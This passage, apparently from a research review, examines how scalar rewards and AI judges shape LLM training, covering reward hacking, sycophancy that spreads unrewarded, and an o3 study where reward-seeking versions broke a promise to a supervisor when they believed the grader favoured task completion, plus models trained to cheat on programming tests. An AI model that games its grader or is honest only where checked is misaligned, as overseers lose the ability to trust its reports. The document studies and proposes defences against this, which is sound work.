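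The researchers had to plant the tricks in the model's earlier training because it almost never produced them by itself. Training then reinforced the tricks only on hard problems, and the group-relative method helps explain why. If one answer in a group of eight gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, its advantage is +2.65. If six of the eight get a reward of 1, the advantage of each is only +0.58. Training therefore reinforces a successful trick most on problems where the model rarely finds a real solution.

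### Traits that the reward never mentions

A habit can spread even if the judge gives no points for it. Suppose a model gives four different answers to a question, each a quarter of the time. Three are accurate, and two of those three are the only answers that open with a compliment. The judge scores only accuracy, so training raises the probability of each accurate answer to 30% and lowers that of the inaccurate one to 10%. Compliments now appear 60% of the time instead of 50%.

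Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that such changes follow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If s is the amount of a trait in an answer and ω is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability, the average level of the trait changes by

$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

In the example, ω is 1.2 for the accurate answers and 0.4 for the other answer. The covariance is 0.1, which matches the ten-point rise. The equation accounts for a change after an update but doesn't predict the next change.

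To test it, the researchers trained a very small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on correctness. In a separate test, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion if the suggestions had been right at least half the time during training, but not if they had been right 25% of the time or less. Following a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so the habit helped the model earn rewards, unlike the compliments in the example. But the experiment shows that a model can become sycophantic without anyone rewarding it for pleasing people.

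A judge can even pass on a preference that has nothing to do with the task. In Kim and Choi (2026), *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, a model wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, which were scored by a judge instructed to love a particular animal, such as elephants. The model received only the scores, but its own preferences sometimes moved towards the judge's favourite, compared with those of a model whose judge preferred another animal. The shift was statistically clear in 17 of the 46 usable settings, but it was small. A fairly typical shift changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%.

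A scalar reward that discards a person's reason for complaining can still, under some conditions, transmit a trace of the judge's preferences. The judges that showed this transfer were copies of the trained model's starting version, and Kim and Choi detected none from judges of a different model family. The reward was also a finely graded probability, so a True or False verdict might transmit less of the judge's preferences.

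### Siding with the grader

All these changes can happen in a model that has no representation of its judge, but some models do reason about how a grader, meaning whatever assigns the score, will treat their answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model may skip difficult software tests out of habit without considering a grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave well while the grader rewards good behaviour. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray piece of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader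 and returned 4.

Such obvious cases are a poor basis for measurement because a model may recognize the test or act on a belief without writing it down. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of it on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Any difference in how the two copies behave then shows whose preference has more influence.

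They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if they said that it rewarded honesty. A late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. The late version had also broken the promise about 87% of the time before it read the documents, so only the belief that honesty would be rewarded changed its behaviour.

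The late versions also followed the grader more on harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the results of conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The researchers also examined two models that had learned to cheat on programming tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained them. The grader's influence on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

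Højmark and colleagues tracked the trend during training in only one run of one model family, and fine-tuning on invented documents may have had side effects they didn't detect. The fictional grader scored programming work, so nobody yet knows whether a model trained on users' replies would learn to follow its judge in the same way. If it did, its good scores would be harder to interpret, because it might be honest only where it expected a judge to check.

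### Models compared with institutions

The clearest parallel with hospitals and schools is that a score can rise faster than the thing it measures. Evidence from outside the scoring revealed this gap in both cases, through patient surveys for England's emergency departments and reference judges for the weak training judge.

Trained models, like the English eye clinic, can neglect what goes unscored, but for a different reason. The clinic neglected follow-up appointments because its hours were limited. A model has no such limit unless the developer restricts the length of its answers, so it can include every fact that might earn credit and leave the reader to find the useful ones. This neglect is not inevitable, since the weighted sum that harmed medical answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* improved appropriateness in writing.

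People who know a scoring formula can look for its weakest point and plan a tactic they have never tried, as the law school did when it considered moving students to its night programme. The experiments by Lyu and colleagues suggest that training is less able to find such tactics, because it can reinforce only what the model already produces occasionally. The size of the reward may also matter less than it did for cheating in Chicago's schools. When Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua raised the bonus for a particular format from 0.3 to 1, its use increased at about the same rate once it had begun. Dividing rewards by their spread may partly explain this, since it cancels some of the difference in size.

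People usually know when they would be gaming a score, and that knowledge can restrain them, as it may have at the London hospital that reported its own poor transplant results. A measure can shape a model that doesn't understand it, and the training algorithm has no such restraint. But a model that merely produces whatever scored well has no reason to hide what it is doing. The o3 results suggest that this difference between people and models may shrink as training continues.

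A model also can't opt out of being judged. Yale and several other law schools stopped taking part in the *U.S. News* ranking in 2022, but if a model refuses to answer, the judge scores the refusal. A model also can't choose easier prompts the way surgeons could choose safer patients. The closest it could come to resisting would be seeking high scores from its grader to avoid changes to some other aim. The definition of reward-seeking covers this possibility, but the o3 experiment doesn't show that it happened.

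The most useful difference for researchers is that they can replace the judge and train again. Mahmoud and colleagues could start from the same model twice and change only the judge, whereas nobody could return England's hospitals to 2001 and try other targets. The study's evidence that a weak judge causes more hacking is therefore more direct than most evidence about rankings, even without repeated runs for each judge.

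Starting again is harder outside the laboratory, because a model's outputs can become training material for later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, while training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, the company unknowingly used a reward that favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. During training, such mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the personality's instructions as in answers written with them.

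Some of the models' answers then became examples for further training, much as a law school's past rank influenced the reputation surveys used to calculate its next rank. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than its predecessor. For its programming tool Codex, the company resorted to a written instruction not to mention goblins.

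## Keeping words beside or instead of the number

OpenAI's instruction to Codex described the fault in one sentence, whereas discouraging goblins with a reward would have required scoring many answers. But a written instruction has to be included with every request, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Several research groups have tried using words during training, either instead of the scalar reward or alongside it.

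### How much of the wording reaches training

Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, arrange training methods by how far they compress a critique. Suppose a tenant says of the model's deposit letter, "The facts are right, but the last line sounds like a threat." From least to most compressed, training might use:

| Training signal | What remains of the tenant's comment |
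|---|---|
| The whole critique | The comment itself, next to the letter it describes |
| A revision | A letter with a gentler last line, but no reason for the change |
| Scores for each step | A high score for the facts and a low one for the last line |
| One preference or score | "Worse than the other letter", or −1 |

Tayal and colleagues group revisions with whole critiques because early methods used a critique to produce a better answer, then trained on the answer and discarded the critique. They rank second the methods that generate many answers and keep only those that pass a filter. That ranking seems too high, since keeping or dropping an answer conveys no more than a yes or no.

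Scores for each step have substantially outperformed scores for whole answers, according to Tayal and colleagues, because they show where the mistake is. But less compression doesn't always mean better training, since single preferences are easy to collect in huge numbers, which can make up for how little information each one contains.

### Why a numerical loss can still carry words

All these methods adjust the model's weights to lower a number called the loss. Training can still use words without first reducing them to a scalar, because a loss, unlike a scalar reward, is a calculation that can take words as inputs. The algorithm works out how each weight affects the result of that calculation.

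Take an answer o to a prompt x. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction

$$A\,\nabla\log p(o\mid x)$$

where A is the advantage and the rest is the direction that makes the answer more probable. If "too long" and "too rude" both earn −1, they cause exactly the same change. Now suppose the model learns to predict the answer with the critique c in view. The direction becomes

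$$\nabla\log p(o\mid x,c)$$

The two complaints now change the weights differently, even if the losses happen to be equal.

### Training on the comment itself

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this second kind of training to build a feedback-conditional policy, a model that writes an answer to fit a comment placed before the question. The model first writes answers, and a judge comments on them. The model then learns to reproduce each answer, good or bad, when given the question and its comment. After training, a user who wants a good answer puts praise before the question.

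In theory, the model learns the probability

$$p(o\mid x,c)\propto p(o\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,o)$$

Suppose a model writes a polite letter 20% of the time and a harsh one 80% of the time. Readers call the polite letter "firm but polite" 90% of the time and the harsh one 5% of the time. When that comment is placed before the letter, the model should write the polite letter 82% of the time, or 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04).

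In a second stage, the model answers more questions with praise placed before each one, and the judge comments on each answer. If the praise was "correct and clear" but the judge calls the answer "correct but rambling", the answer becomes an example of a rambling answer.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and general reasoning. GPT-5-nano commented on each answer and scored it in the same response, so training on the comments could be compared directly with GRPO training on scores from the same source. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 27.0% to 38.7% with comments and to 38.4% with scores. In general reasoning, accuracy was 47.8% with comments and 47.5% with the best scalar method. Both comparisons are ties, since changing the number of prompts per round moved the mathematics result by 3.4 points.

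The method also used some scalars. In the first stage, Luo and colleagues used the known solutions to pick one correct and one incorrect answer per question, and used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

The comments did preserve distinctions that a score would have lost. On one mathematics test, the model got 68.5% right when given a positive comment first and 17.1% when given a negative one. A comment that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 22.7% to 74.3%. A test that counts only correct answers doesn't measure this kind of control, so the ties may understate what comments could do for tasks like writing letters or giving advice, which Luo and colleagues didn't test.

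Comments about length made training unstable. When the praise placed before a question mentioned conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, the judge praised them for being concise, and training on that praise made later answers shorter still. Training stabilized after the researchers removed such comments.

### Using critiques to find better answers

In group-relative training, a model learns nothing from a question if all its answers fail. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques to make such questions useful for training. In Critique-GRPO, the model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, and each gets a critique and a reward of 1 or 0. If all the answers are wrong, the model rewrites them using the critiques. The algorithm adds some of the rewrites to the group, choosing correct ones first, and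 trains the model on the whole group with scalar rewards.

If four answers fail and one rewrite succeeds, the average reward is 0.2. This method subtracts the average from each reward without dividing by the spread, so the rewrite gets an advantage of +0.8 and each failed answer gets −0.2. Training treats the rewrite as if the model had produced it without help, and gives extra weight to words the model would have been unlikely to produce. The critique's details never enter the reward, but they affect which answers there are to reward.

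Zhang and colleagues explain the advantage by counting possibilities. Suppose a solution has six steps with ten options at each. A model that learns only whether the final result is right may have to try up to a million combinations. If a critique identifies the first wrong step each time, about 60 tries are enough, and if it also supplies the correction, about six. These estimates assume the critiques are right. A score for each step could also identify the wrong one without words, but supplying the correction usually requires them.

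The researchers varied the critique while training Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Average on eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0 |
| Scalar rewards only (Dr. GRPO) | 42.7 |
| Critique-GRPO, told only that the solution is incorrect | 44.6 |
| Critique-GRPO, also told the correct answer | 45.3 |
| Critique-GRPO, with a step-by-step critique from GPT-4o | 47.1 |

Telling the model that its solution is incorrect conveys no more than a reward of 0, so the third row is a rough scalar control. It accounts for just under half of the 4.4-point gain over scalar rewards. That part must come from the extra attempts and how the algorithm weights them, while the rest depended on what the critique contained.

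GPT-4o's critiques provided some extra supervision, because GPT-4o is a stronger model than Qwen3-8B and its critiques could include a correct solution. But a stronger critic doesn't seem essential, since Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1 when it criticized its own answers, compared with 68.3 using GPT-4o's critiques and 64.5 with scalar rewards alone.

The weighting mattered more than one might expect. When Zhang and colleagues added the components one by one, a random rewrite improved the average by 0.6 points, choosing better rewrites added 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely words added 3.1. Adding them in a different order might have changed these gains, but the critiques clearly needed the numerical weighting to have much effect.

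When an already trained model retried problems it had failed four times, it solved 7% of them after being told only that it was wrong and 55% after receiving a full critique. The critique's advantage was much smaller in the final tests, where the model had to answer without one.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, use a similar method, DITTO, for tasks where quality is often a matter of judgment. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate people, for example by haggling over a price or choosing the reply a particular person would write. A judge, usually GPT-5-nano, scores each draft and comments on it. The model then writes a second version with the comments in view. Both versions help train the model to respond without comments, so the judge's words are available only during training.

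In one negotiation, the judge's criticisms changed during training while its score stayed the same, so anyone following only the number would have missed the change. Early on, the judge gave the model 7 for believability and criticized it for repeating itself and lecturing the buyer. A hundred steps later, the judge gave it another 7 but criticized its convoluted bonus schemes.

Across ten tasks, the average score was 0.533 before training, 0.678 with GRPO and 0.726 with DITTO, which did better than GRPO on eight tasks and worse on two. The tests used 100 examples per task, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. GRPO used the same data and settings, but DITTO wrote a second version of every draft and so may have had twice as many answers to learn from. Sun and colleagues could find out how much the comments contributed by giving the model only its score before it writes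 the second version.

### Using people's critiques to train the judge

Models wrote the comments in all those experiments, but *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques written by people to train a judge, which reads two answers, writes a critique and picks the better one. Developers usually reward such a judge for picking the right answer. Since guessing is right half the time, this often rewards a judge for a bad critique.

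The researchers had 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with human critiques. A larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned each critique into a list of key points. A helper model learned to write such lists for comparisons without a human critique, and another learned to check whether the judge's critique covered each point. If it covers m points correctly, omits u and misstates e, its score is

$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

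If the critique covers three key points, omits one and misstates one, q is 6/9, or 0.67. The judge receives q as a bonus only if it picks the right answer. If all its attempts pick the wrong answer, it revises one of them after being shown the key points and the errors in its critique, but it isn't told which answer was right. After training, the judge works without this help.

With Qwen3-4B as the judge, the average on seven tests was 65.9 when training used only correct picks. Two earlier methods that turned human critiques into a scalar bonus scored 65.9 and 66.3, and EnGRICH scored 69.2. This comparison favours keeping the critiques' structure, but it doesn't isolate the effect of structure, because EnGRICH also had Qwen3.7-Max's annotations and the revised attempts, while one of the two scalar methods could use only the 12,000 comparisons with critiques.

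Removing parts of the method from a larger judge, Gemma3-12B, helps show where the gain comes from. The full method averaged 70.3 on the seven tests, compared with 69.3 without the revisions and 68.2 without the bonus. When the researchers stopped training the list-writing model after it had learned from the human critiques, the average fell to 66.7, below the judge's 67.4 with no critiques. The key points improved the judge's average only after further training, which used the known preferences in all 60,000 comparisons.

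A test by Li and colleagues provides better evidence for the value of people's words. They used the same 60,000 comparisons and correct picks throughout, but varied the number of human critiques from none to 12,000. The judge improved as the number of critiques grew, although more critiques also meant more annotation by Qwen3.7-Max.

A model trained with the EnGRICH judge scored 42.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.5 for one whose judge had learned only from correct picks. EnGRICH uses words to improve the scalar reward, so the trained model benefits from better judgments, but it still receives only the reward and not the reasons for it.

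*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu et al., 2026) uses human reasons more directly. Its data include one or two sentences from an annotator explaining each preference. The judge writes an assessment without this explanation in its context. Training then moves its next-token probabilities towards those the same model produces with the explanation included. OpenClaw-RL uses its hints in much the same way. If an annotator found an answer hard to read, the judge becomes more likely to consider readability. The loss compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary at every position, so it contains much more information than a verdict on the assessment.

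Hong and colleagues compared training a judge with reasons to training it on the same dataset using only correct verdicts. For a 30-billion-parameter judge, the overall averages on two tests were almost equal, at 80.2 with reasons and 80.3 without. The judge trained with reasons scored higher, at 82.5, only when training ignored the 70% of positions where the reason had most increased the model's certainty about the next token. It then did better on general chat (80.5 against 74.1) but worse on one set of mathematics questions (84.2 against 87.4). Hong and colleagues argue that reasons help most when the criteria are hard to choose, whereas in mathematics it is already clear that the answer should be correct.

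### The same labels as a score, categories or words

The cleanest comparison comes from robotics. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, trained simulated robots on recordings of good and bad attempts at a task. A program labelled each action with a phrase about progress, another about whether the action was good, and a third about how to move. The researchers then trained controllers with the labels reduced to a score, sorted into categories, or kept as words. The success rates on four of the eight tasks, for the simpler of two kinds of controller, were:

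| Task | No labels | Score | Categories | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push two blocks to their targets | 34.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% | 47.2% |
| Put a lid on a box | 54.8% | 63.6% | 82.0% | 80.4% |
| Hammer a nail | 96.0% | 90.0% | 75.6% | 99.2% |
| Park a car | 96.4% | 96.8% | 100% | 96.8% |

Words beat the score on seven of the eight tasks and tied on parking. They beat categories on six, though many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the labels, success at closing the box fell from 80.4% to 55.6%, about the same as with no labels. The benefit therefore came from the labels' accurate descriptions, not just from having text in the training.

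The program assembled these labels from stock phrases, using measurements such as the distance to an object. The experiment shows that a score can discard useful information, but not how well a language model would learn from ordinary replies such as a tenant's complaint, which are much less regular than these labels.

The categories are similar to a vector, or list of separate scores, which is a compromise between words and a scalar. In the painkiller example, the answer with only the correct dose and the answer with everything except the correct dose both earned 0.5. Scored separately on dose, side effects and advice to see a doctor, they would get (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so a developer could tell them apart.

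Separate scores are also easy to monitor. In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, each participant in a conversation had secrets to keep. The judge scored several qualities, but GRPO trained on a single combined reward, and the model became worse at keeping secrets. Training with comments preserved this ability better. A developer who tracked the secrecy score separately could have noticed the decline, and might have prevented it by rejecting any version of the model that scored below a limit. Sun and colleagues didn't include such a limit in their comparison, so it doesn't show that words were needed to prevent the leaks.

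If a developer simply adds the scores up again, most of the advantage disappears. Suppose quality k has weight w_k and its own advantage A_k. The change to the weights for one answer is then

$$\Bigl(\sum_k w_kA_k\Bigr)\nabla\log p(o\mid x)$$

Combining the list of scores turns it into one multiplier for the answer. To keep the scores separate in training, the developer has to apply them to different parts of the answer, use some of them as limits, or train a model that can take different priorities as instructions. Even then, the scores cover only the qualities someone chose in advance.

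### What words cost

A mistaken critique can teach a model a particular error, whereas a mistaken score can make a good answer less likely. In the Critique-GRPO experiments, GPT-4o produced a usable critique for only 60% of the trained model's persistent failures. When the researchers swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques' conclusions, training became unstable and performance fell. Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write labels for the box task, but its advice on how to move matched their program's advice only 18.8% of the time. The controller trained on those labels did no better than the one trained on shuffled labels.

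Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained on whole critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong, and that someone could write feedback to manipulate a model. A hostile user can do only limited harm with a −1, but could use a written paragraph to recommend a product or a dangerous dose.

A person's own words may not reach training, even when their critique is accurate. Qwen3.7-Max turned human critiques into key points in EnGRICH, and the judge in OpenClaw-RL turns replies into short hints. If a cook responds to a bean recipe with "You left out the boiling! People get ill from this," a model might shorten it to "mention boiling the beans first". This keeps the correction but omits why it was urgent. A paraphrase, like a score, depends on someone's decision about what matters.

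This simplification may even improve training results. When Yang and colleagues rewrote their program's labels in more varied and natural language without changing the meaning, success on the box task fell from 80.4% to 68.0%. In a smaller version of Luo and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the untrained model's accuracy was 27.0%. Training on comments in the style of an ordinary user raised it to 32.8%, and comments in the style of a professional reviewer raised it to 35.3%. Developers therefore have a practical reason to tidy people's replies before training on them.

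Written comments are also harder to audit in bulk than scores. A developer can average ten million scores in seconds and see when they fell, but finding a pattern in ten million comments takes another model or a set of categories, and both discard detail again. Luo and colleagues could trace their unstable training to comments about conciseness partly because they had plotted average answer length.

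## Checking for losses and limiting the damage

OpenAI was already training its next model by the time it traced ChatGPT's goblins to a reward. A developer who looks for such losses has a better chance of catching them in time. The steps below follow the order of a training run. Researchers have measured how well some of them work, and the rest are proposals.

| When | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
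| Before training | Have people compare answers that got the same score | Proposal |
| Before training | List what matters and is unscored | Proposal for people, tested in an automated form |
| Before training | Test the judge against stronger judges | Tested |
| During training | Have reference judges score the same answers | Tested |
| During training | Have reference judges compare answers without the rubric | Tested on finished models |
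| During training | Stop when the reference judges see no more improvement | Proposal based on tested signals |
| After training | Read a sample of people's original replies | Proposal |

### Answers with the same score

Giving two answers the same reward treats them as interchangeable. Before training starts, a developer can find out whether people agree.

Suppose a developer plans to train on the painkiller rubric, with its criteria for dose, side effects and advice to see a doctor. A judge scores a few thousand answers, and the developer picks 100 pairs with equal rewards. Three readers, one of them a pharmacist, see the pairs without the scores and say whether the two answers differ in a way that would matter to a patient. At least two readers say yes for 30 pairs. The readers also see 50 pairs in which one answer is only a harmless paraphrase of the other, and they flag 3 of those, or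 6%. If they raise false alarms at the same rate in the main set and miss nothing, about 26 of the 100 ties hide a real difference. The developer then sorts the 30 flagged pairs by reason:

| What separates the two answers | Pairs | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| One has the right dose, and the other makes up the points elsewhere | 12 | Make the dose compulsory |
| Only one warns people with kidney disease | 10 | Add a criterion |
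| Both mention side effects, but one explains them far better | 8 | Use ratings instead of true/false verdicts |

If 30% of pairs tie, which is typical of the true/false verdicts in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and a quarter of the tied pairs differ in some important way, then about two of the 28 pairs in a group of eight answers have an important difference that the scores don't show.

At two minutes a pair, the three readers need 15 hours in total. The result is rough with only 100 pairs, since a count of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 40%. Two readers can also outvote the one who knows about kidney disease, so the developer should look at pairs that only one reader flagged. The check misses pairs that the judge put in the wrong order, which need a separate sample.

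The same exercise works for replies. When two complaints have the same score, it is more useful to ask readers whether the model should have learned something different from each than whether the complaints differ, since readers will nearly always say they do.

### What the rubric leaves out

In the interview with Ossandón and colleagues, Espeland suggests that managers ask, "what is important that is not being measured here?" Her example is organizational culture, which managers call fundamental but seldom measure. A survey might capture some of it, but managers need to attend to things like morale whether or not they are measured.

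A rubric writer can start by checking the balance between what an answer should contain and what it should avoid. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on came from a dataset generated by language models, and they put about 90% of the weight on content. Having doctors write the criteria reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it, since the physicians' criteria in HealthBench put 76.1% of the weight on content and 22.5% on avoiding faults.

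Models can also search for what a rubric omits. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a system that repairs a rubric before any training. A model first writes a rubric from the user's request. An attacker then tries to write an answer that passes every criterion but still fails the user. In one example, the rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks.

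A separate judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the scores, decides whether the fault is real and serious. If it is, another model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds the rest of the rubric still sound. The cycle runs up to seven times and stops early after three rounds without a change.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was already known. Rubrics written straight from the request identified the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer. On one benchmark, the average rose from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

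Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults without writing a faulty answer. This is a reason for people, too, to work from actual answers instead of thinking of omissions in the abstract.

The gains in training were smaller. When the researchers trained three Qwen models on 2,000 real requests, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but some leads were tiny. Qwen3-4B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 40.0% before training, 42.2% with a simple checklist method and 42.4% with RubricArmor. Yang and colleagues call their evidence on reward hacking indirect, because they compared finished models and didn't track whether the training reward and outside judgments diverged.

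Each rubric takes many model calls, though the developer pays for them only once. A more serious limitation is that the same model serves as writer, attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer. If it hasn't learned that a painkiller can harm people with kidney disease, it won't add the warning to the rubric in any of the five roles.

### Watching the judge and deciding when to stop

A developer can test a judge cheaply before relying on it. Mahmoud and colleagues tested five candidate judges on answers to 1,000 medical prompts and compared each verdict with the majority verdict of their reference judges. GPT-5 agreed on 92.6% of criteria, and gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model, on 90.4%. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9%. It was too lenient, wrongly crediting 37.1% of the criteria and wrongly rejecting only 1.0%. A model trained with such a lenient judge would earn little extra reward for better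 answers.

Once training begins, the developer needs a measure that the reward can't influence. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the model also answered 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts, and both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers against physicians' criteria that the training never used. The score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini for the same answers kept rising, to 72%.

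The developer could use this divergence to decide when to stop training. For example, they might stop once the reference score has gone five checks without a new best, then return to the best version. In that run, training would have ended around step 340, and the developer would have kept the model from about step 240.

Such a rule can still miss a fault in the rubric. It would have done so in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, where only judging without the rubric revealed the decline. At some of the checks, the reference judges should therefore also compare the new answers with the untrained model's answers without using the rubric. The developer could stop training if the judges begin to favour the untrained model's answers.

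Yang and colleagues at Scale AI used Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for periodic checks because it cost about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. The self-internalization gap costs less to measure but misses the same problems as a reference judge with a rubric.

The version that scores best in 30 checks probably did so partly by luck, so the developer should test it again on new prompts. People or a different judge need to run that final test, because the reference judge has already helped to choose the model.

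### Changing the rubric during training

Yang and colleagues at Scale AI also tested a way to make a rubric harder to exploit. Their method, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random selection of criteria at each training step. If m_k is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out, the reward becomes

$$\tilde r=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

with the same weights w_k and verdicts z_k as in an ordinary rubric reward. All 16 answers to a prompt face the same selection, since comparing answers scored on different criteria would be unfair. The next step draws a new selection, and at least three criteria always remain.

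A model can learn to open every answer with a tidy summary if doing so always earns points for the criterion "well organized". If that criterion counts only some of the time, the trick should earn points less reliably than a good answer does. The table gives the stronger judge's average score late in training (steps 400 to 600). The science test used 368 research questions.

| Model size and subject | All criteria | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
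|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

No dropout setting did worse than training on all the criteria, but most of the medical gains are too small to trust. The researchers repeated only one dropout run, the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine with half the criteria dropped. The second run scored 23.1, almost the same as without dropout, so the three-point gain in the table may be luck. The science result for the largest model is more convincing, because the model gained more than six points at both dropout rates.

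Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak when trained on all the criteria and 16.4 points when half of them were dropped. The peaks differed by only about two points. The best version trained on all the criteria scored 67.5, while the dropout version averaged 57.4 later in training. A developer who can afford reference judges would therefore gain more by stopping training near the peak. Dropout suits a developer who can't check often, since it needs no extra calls to the judge.

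Dropping more criteria isn't always better. At a 60% dropout rate, the largest model's medical score was 27.7, slightly below its score without dropout. Duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If two criteria measure the same thing and each is dropped half the time, both are absent only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit. This improved scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six settings they reported, although in the one setting with repeated runs, dropping criteria separately scored higher in the earlier pair of runs.

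A rubric contains some criteria that a developer would never want to ignore, such as whether the dose is correct. If each update drops half the criteria, a wrong dose would go unpenalized in about half of the updates. The researchers mention protecting such criteria as a possible extension, but they didn't test it.

### Law schools that left the ranking

*U.S. News* changed its formula too, after some of the schools it ranked refused to cooperate. In *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report*, Yale's law dean, Gerken (2022), announced on 16 November that the school would stop taking part in a ranking that had put it first every year, and complained that some of its most valuable initiatives "perversely work to lower our scores". IAALS's *Law Schools Pull Out of U.S. News Rankings* (2022) reports that Harvard, Berkeley, Georgetown, Columbia and Stanford also withdrew within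 weeks.

On 2 January 2023, the magazine wrote to deans that it would revise the formula. TaxProf Blog's *Methodology Changes In The New 2024 U.S. News Law School Rankings* (2023) lists the weights before and after:

| Component | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Employment and bar exam results | 21% | 58% |
| Reputation surveys | 40% | 25% |
| Entrants' test scores and grades, and the acceptance rate | 21% | 10% |
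| Graduates' debt | 5% | 0% |
| Spending and financial aid per student | 10% | 0% |
| Students per teacher and per librarian | 3% | 7% |

The new weights reduced some of the old distortions. A school has less reason to use scholarships to attract students with high test scores now that the median LSAT score counts for 5% instead of 11.25%. The surveys also carry less of a lucky lead into the next year, 2.5 points of a 10-point lead instead of 4.

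Another change met one of Yale's complaints. ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts* reports that the magazine began giving full credit for long-term fellowships that law schools fund, if the job requires passing the bar. It had given them less credit because, according to The College Fix, it wanted to know whether schools helped students find work on the open market. Full credit removes a penalty for supporting public-interest careers, but it also lets a school raise its employment figure by paying its own graduates.

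The ranking also became more volatile. *The Silly U.S. News Law School Rankings* (Tobin, 2024) had predicted that the heavy weight on jobs and bar results would cause large swings unless the magazine averaged several years of results. It now averages two years of employment results (TaxProf Blog, 2026), but Miami and Louisville still each rose 22 places in April 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings*.

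The magazine kept ranking the schools that withdrew, using public data from the American Bar Association, and in 2025 Yale still shared first place with Stanford. Tipping the Scales' *Major Changes Across New US News Law School Ranking* quotes the magazine's rule that it discards a school's ratings of other schools if that school withheld its own data. For the 2026 edition, 157 of 198 law schools answered the survey. The boycott helped to change the formula within seven weeks, but the magazine still gave each school a single rank.

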